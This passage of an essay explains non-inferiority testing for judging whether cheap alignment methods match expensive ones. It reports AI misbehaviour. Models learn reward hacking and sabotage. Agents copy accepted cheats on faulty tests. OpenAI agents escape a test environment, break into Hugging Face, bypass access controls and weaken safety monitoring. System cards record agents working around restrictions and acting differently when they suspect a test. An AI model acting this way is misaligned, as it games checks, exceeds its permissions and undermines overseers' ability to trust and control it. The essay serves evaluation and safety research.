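or 0.70 points. The difference isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.15), and it would be easy to report that the two methods are equally safe. But that doesn't follow. The test only found that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance if the methods were equal. A gap this size could also easily arise if the cheap method were really two points worse.

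To show that the cheap method is close enough, the researcher has to choose the largest acceptable difference, called the non-inferiority margin, and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference is

$$1.00 + 1.645 \times 0.70 \approx 2.15 \text{ points}.$$

With a margin of two points, the cheap method fails because the test was too small to rule out that it is two points worse. The failure doesn't prove that it is. If the true rates are 3% and 2%, each model would need to answer about 3,000 prompts to give the cheap method an 80% chance of passing.

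A worse method can pass just because the test is small if "no significant difference" is treated as equality. For example, if the cheap method gives harmful answers to 6 of 100 prompts and the expensive baseline to 2 of 100, the difference isn't statistically significant, even though the cheap method gave three times as many harmful answers.

A method can pass even if it is significantly worse than the baseline. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 prompts. Both give harmful answers to 15 of them, only the cheap model does to another 15, and only the baseline does to another 5. The rates are still 3% and 2%, but comparing the models prompt by prompt removes much of the noise. The difference is now statistically significant, but its upper confidence bound is 1.73 points, which is within the margin.

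Non-inferiority tests come from medicine. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) describes them as a way to gather evidence that a drug works, usually when researchers can't run a trial to show that it is superior to, for instance, a placebo. Europe's medicines regulator, the EMA, asks for a one-sided 97.5% bound, which is stricter than the 95% used above. Using 97.5% would raise the bound in the first example from 2.15 to 2.37 points.

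Some AI researchers now use these tests too. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of rules for AI agents, set a reward margin of 0.10 in advance and tested six variants on the same 15 tasks. Four variants failed because their intervals were wider than the margin, which the paper treats as a sign of too little data, not of harm. Two runs of one configuration changed the reward by −0.133 and +0.133. Repeating the same 15 tasks doesn't fix this, because the repeats aren't independent.

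### Choosing the margin

The EMA requires both clinical and statistical reasons for a margin and gives no general rule for choosing one. There can't be a general rule for alignment either, because the acceptable margin depends on how much harm the answers could do. When the baseline's rate of harmful answers is 2%, a margin of two percentage points allows that rate to double. A service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a month would then give up to 200 more harmful answers a month. That might be tolerable if the answers are crude jokes, but not if they are instructions for making poison.

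The margin also has to be small compared with what the expensive method achieves. Let G be the baseline's improvement over the starting model and M the margin. A cheap method whose true difference from the baseline is within the margin recovers at least this share of the gain:

$$1 - \frac{M}{G}.$$

If expensive training reduced harmful answers from 12% to 2%, a cheap method must recover at least 80% of that gain to be within two percentage points of the expensive one. If expensive training only reduced them from 3.5% to 2%, the starting model is already within that margin, so a cheap method that changes nothing would pass if the test were large enough.

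A draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency lists benefit over a placebo, non-inferiority to an active drug, and non-inferiority of risks as separate aims. For alignment, the starting model replaces the placebo. Risks need their own margins, at least for lost capability and unnecessary refusals. These two risks also matter when comparing alignment taxes at equal safety.

Researchers should also choose the margin before they see the results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that call tools, tested a seven-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. All five comparisons fell within it. The paper rightly calls this analysis exploratory, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a margin wide enough to include them.

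Small losses can add up when the baseline keeps changing. If each new method is allowed to be one point worse than the last, the fifth could be five points worse than the original even though every method passed its comparison. Including the original baseline in each study prevents this.

### Misbehaviour after expensive training

Matching an expensive baseline is worth little if the baseline misbehaves in situations the test doesn't cover. Anthropic studied such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded.

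The researchers took a pretrained model, gave it information about ways to cheat, and trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools over many steps. A model aligned by a cheap method could match this one on every chat test, but that wouldn't show how safe either model is as an agent.

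One of the remedies, inoculation prompting, was itself very cheap. Developers add an instruction during training that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, then remove it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a 75% to 90% reduction in the misalignment caused by reward hacking.

*Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) suggests why telling a model to cheat might, surprisingly, make it better behaved. If the prompt already produces the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to behave that way everywhere. Its experiments used only SFT, so the reinforcement learning result is important additional evidence.

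Choosing the instruction can also take little compute. A different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), found that the more an instruction produces the unwanted behaviour before training, the less of it tends to remain after training with that instruction. Developers can therefore compare many candidate instructions without a training run for each.

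Inoculation has limits. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that with a refined version, anyone could still get the unwanted behaviour by explicitly asking for it. In Anthropic's study, the prompt supplemented an expensive run of reinforcement learning rather than replacing it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Released models that behave well alone can also behave badly in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade special treatment of the test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Writing code to pass the faulty test anyway counted as cheating.

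When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
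|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% is much higher than luna's 7% when it worked alone. Most of the difference probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when that sentence was added, compared with 4 of 68 agents in a team with an empty record and no such sentence.

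Catching cheats wasn't enough to stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat was accepted than after. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, and 82% did when it was marked as accepted.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So "as good as an expensively trained model" could mean never cheating or cheating most of the time, depending on which company's model is the baseline. Vaid had no access to the models' starting points, so the experiments can't show which part of the training made the difference. The ranking may also depend on the setup, because in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model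 copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating also didn't always carry over from one problem to the next. In networks of 256 agents, it spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Still, a researcher who tested a cheap method only on agents working alone would have missed nearly all the baseline's misbehaviour.

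### OpenAI's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to reward hacking. The agents were working on 898 very hard security problems and attacked outside systems partly to look for solutions. The set included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had solved, and those made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on a message board they had built without permission.

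Expensive training seems to have made the problem worse. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files, networks and grading code became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced this behaviour.

The incident is weaker evidence about finished products. The main model was for internal research, it ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed what alignment training it had received. However, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

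OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during these problems. Using the production version of ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the rate of attacks more than 100-fold, a large effect for a cheap supplement to expensive training.

OpenAI had published 19 incidents by 16 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an internal model bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader marked some of its answers correct. Four days later, the company described two more cases, in which agents weakened its safety monitoring during routine coding work. It had no "satisfying explanation" for them (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

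A list of incidents can't give a failure rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many tasks ran without trouble. It can't rank companies either, because the count depends heavily on what each company publishes. Of 24 incidents that the evaluation group METR collected from public documents for *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI post.

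But the incidents do make matching a frontier model a poor substitute for a safety requirement. OpenAI itself doesn't think the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026).

### Narrow, low-risk uses

For some uses, a cheap method doesn't need to match the expensive baseline. Suppose a town library uses a small model to sort incoming emails into ten categories, and staff read every email. As a chatbot, this model might give harmful answers to 15% of dangerous requests, compared with 2% for the baseline, a gap larger than any sensible margin would allow. In the library, it can't answer dangerous requests because the software accepts only the ten labels as output and the model has no other tools.

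The library should base its requirements on the harm its system could actually cause, such as sending an urgent complaint to the wrong place. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. To show that the model misroutes at most 1% of urgent emails, the library could test it on 300 such emails and require no mistakes.

More refusal training might even make this system worse, because a model that refuses to process abusive text could fail on the emails that staff most need to see. Good refusal scores after small-data tuning would be irrelevant for the same reason.

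This argument holds only while the use stays narrow. If the library later lets the model write replies, it will need new requirements and tests. Most of the safety also comes from the limits on the output, so the library's success wouldn't be evidence that the cheap method aligns models in general.

A low-risk setting may still need its own tests. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) gives the example of a Norwegian public agency choosing between models for a pilot service offering guidance to the public. The agency needs to know which model is safer in Norwegian and under Norwegian rules, but there may be no suitable benchmark. A model that matches an expensive baseline on English refusal tests could still give people wrong information about their rights.

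### What developers check before release

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, mostly compare a model with its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers harmful requests, attempts to get around refusals, factual errors, deception and unauthorised actions. The table shows some alignment results for GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
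|---|---|---|
| Retried or bypassed an action that an automatic reviewer had refused | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated internal coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra is clearly better than Sol on these tests, but that doesn't show it is good enough. It still worked around restrictions in 19% of trials. In the coding data, 34 serious cases were flagged in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 such cases. OpenAI warns that most of its tests are deliberately hard and that its internal coding work differs from customers' use, so none of these figures is a forecast for ordinary users.

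The tests produced no cases in the most severe category, actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, zero cases in 54,218 tasks gives an upper bound on their rate of about one in 18,000, assuming the monitor would have caught every case.

In tests with images, Astra did slightly worse than Sol on hateful content, and OpenAI describes the decline as not statistically significant. As in the worked example, the lack of significance alone doesn't show that the two models are equal. Readers would also need an upper bound on the decline and a margin to compare it with.

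Anthropic made a similar comparison in its June 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describing Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. "Low" is a judgement about the absolute level, but it is hard to test without a stated limit. According to the system card, Anthropic also largely handled some child-safety problems by changing the system prompt, while it worked on a training fix for later models. A cheap method was evidently sufficient for that release.

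Developers use some absolute thresholds. OpenAI classed Astra as having reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which triggered stricter safeguards. That threshold is for capability and doesn't limit how often a model may misbehave. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that can block internal use of a model. These are closer to a fixed standard, but in the card OpenAI reports its alignment results as comparisons with Sol, not against a pass mark. The card also describes stricter limits for users under 18 on topics such as eating disorders and sexual content, so the same model has to meet different requirements for different users.

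The card also compares a cheap method with retraining. OpenAI tested both models on workplace tasks, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval.

| Unwanted outcome | Sol | Sol with the policy | Astra | Astra with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

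If Astra without the policy is the expensive baseline, adding the policy to Sol recovered 70% of the gain overall, 98% on unauthorised transactions and 54% on data leaks. With a two-point margin, Sol with the policy might pass on transactions, where it was 0.6 points worse, but it would almost certainly fail on data leaks, where it was 4.5 points worse. (Astra is a newer model, not Sol with more alignment training, so these shares are only a rough guide.)

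A company that plans to give an agent access to its bank account would reach a different conclusion, because even the best combination made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of these adversarial tests. The company would be sensible to require a person's approval for every payment, whichever model it uses.

### The case for each standard

The best argument for the relative standard is that the failure rate in a test is usually a bad estimate of the failure rate in real use, while a comparison between two models can still be informative. Developers choose hard prompts, and automatic judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it adds about one percentage point to each model's failure rate. That error mostly cancels in the difference between the two models, but it could push a model over a fixed limit of 2.5%. The relative standard also fits the research question of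 whether a cheap method can replace an expensive one, and it doesn't require agreement on how much harm is acceptable.

Errors don't always cancel, though. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra mentioned in its chain of thought that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If models behave better when they suspect a test, this difference favours Astra. OpenAI still found 57% fewer serious flags for Astra after excluding cases where either model showed this awareness. That reduces the concern, but a model may notice a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw signs of test awareness in about half of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

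The fixed standard is a better basis for release decisions, because people harmed by a model are no better off if another model would have harmed them just as often. It also doesn't change when a company picks a weaker baseline. In the worked example, the cheap method's 3% rate has a one-sided upper bound of about 3.9%, so the method would meet a 5% limit despite failing the two-point margin. With a 1% limit, neither model would be acceptable, even if they were shown to be equal.

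Showing that a serious harm is rare enough takes a very large test. To support a limit of one failure in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 realistic, independent trials with no failures. For uses where even that rate is too high, testing alone can't provide enough assurance, and the developer has to restrict what the model can do.
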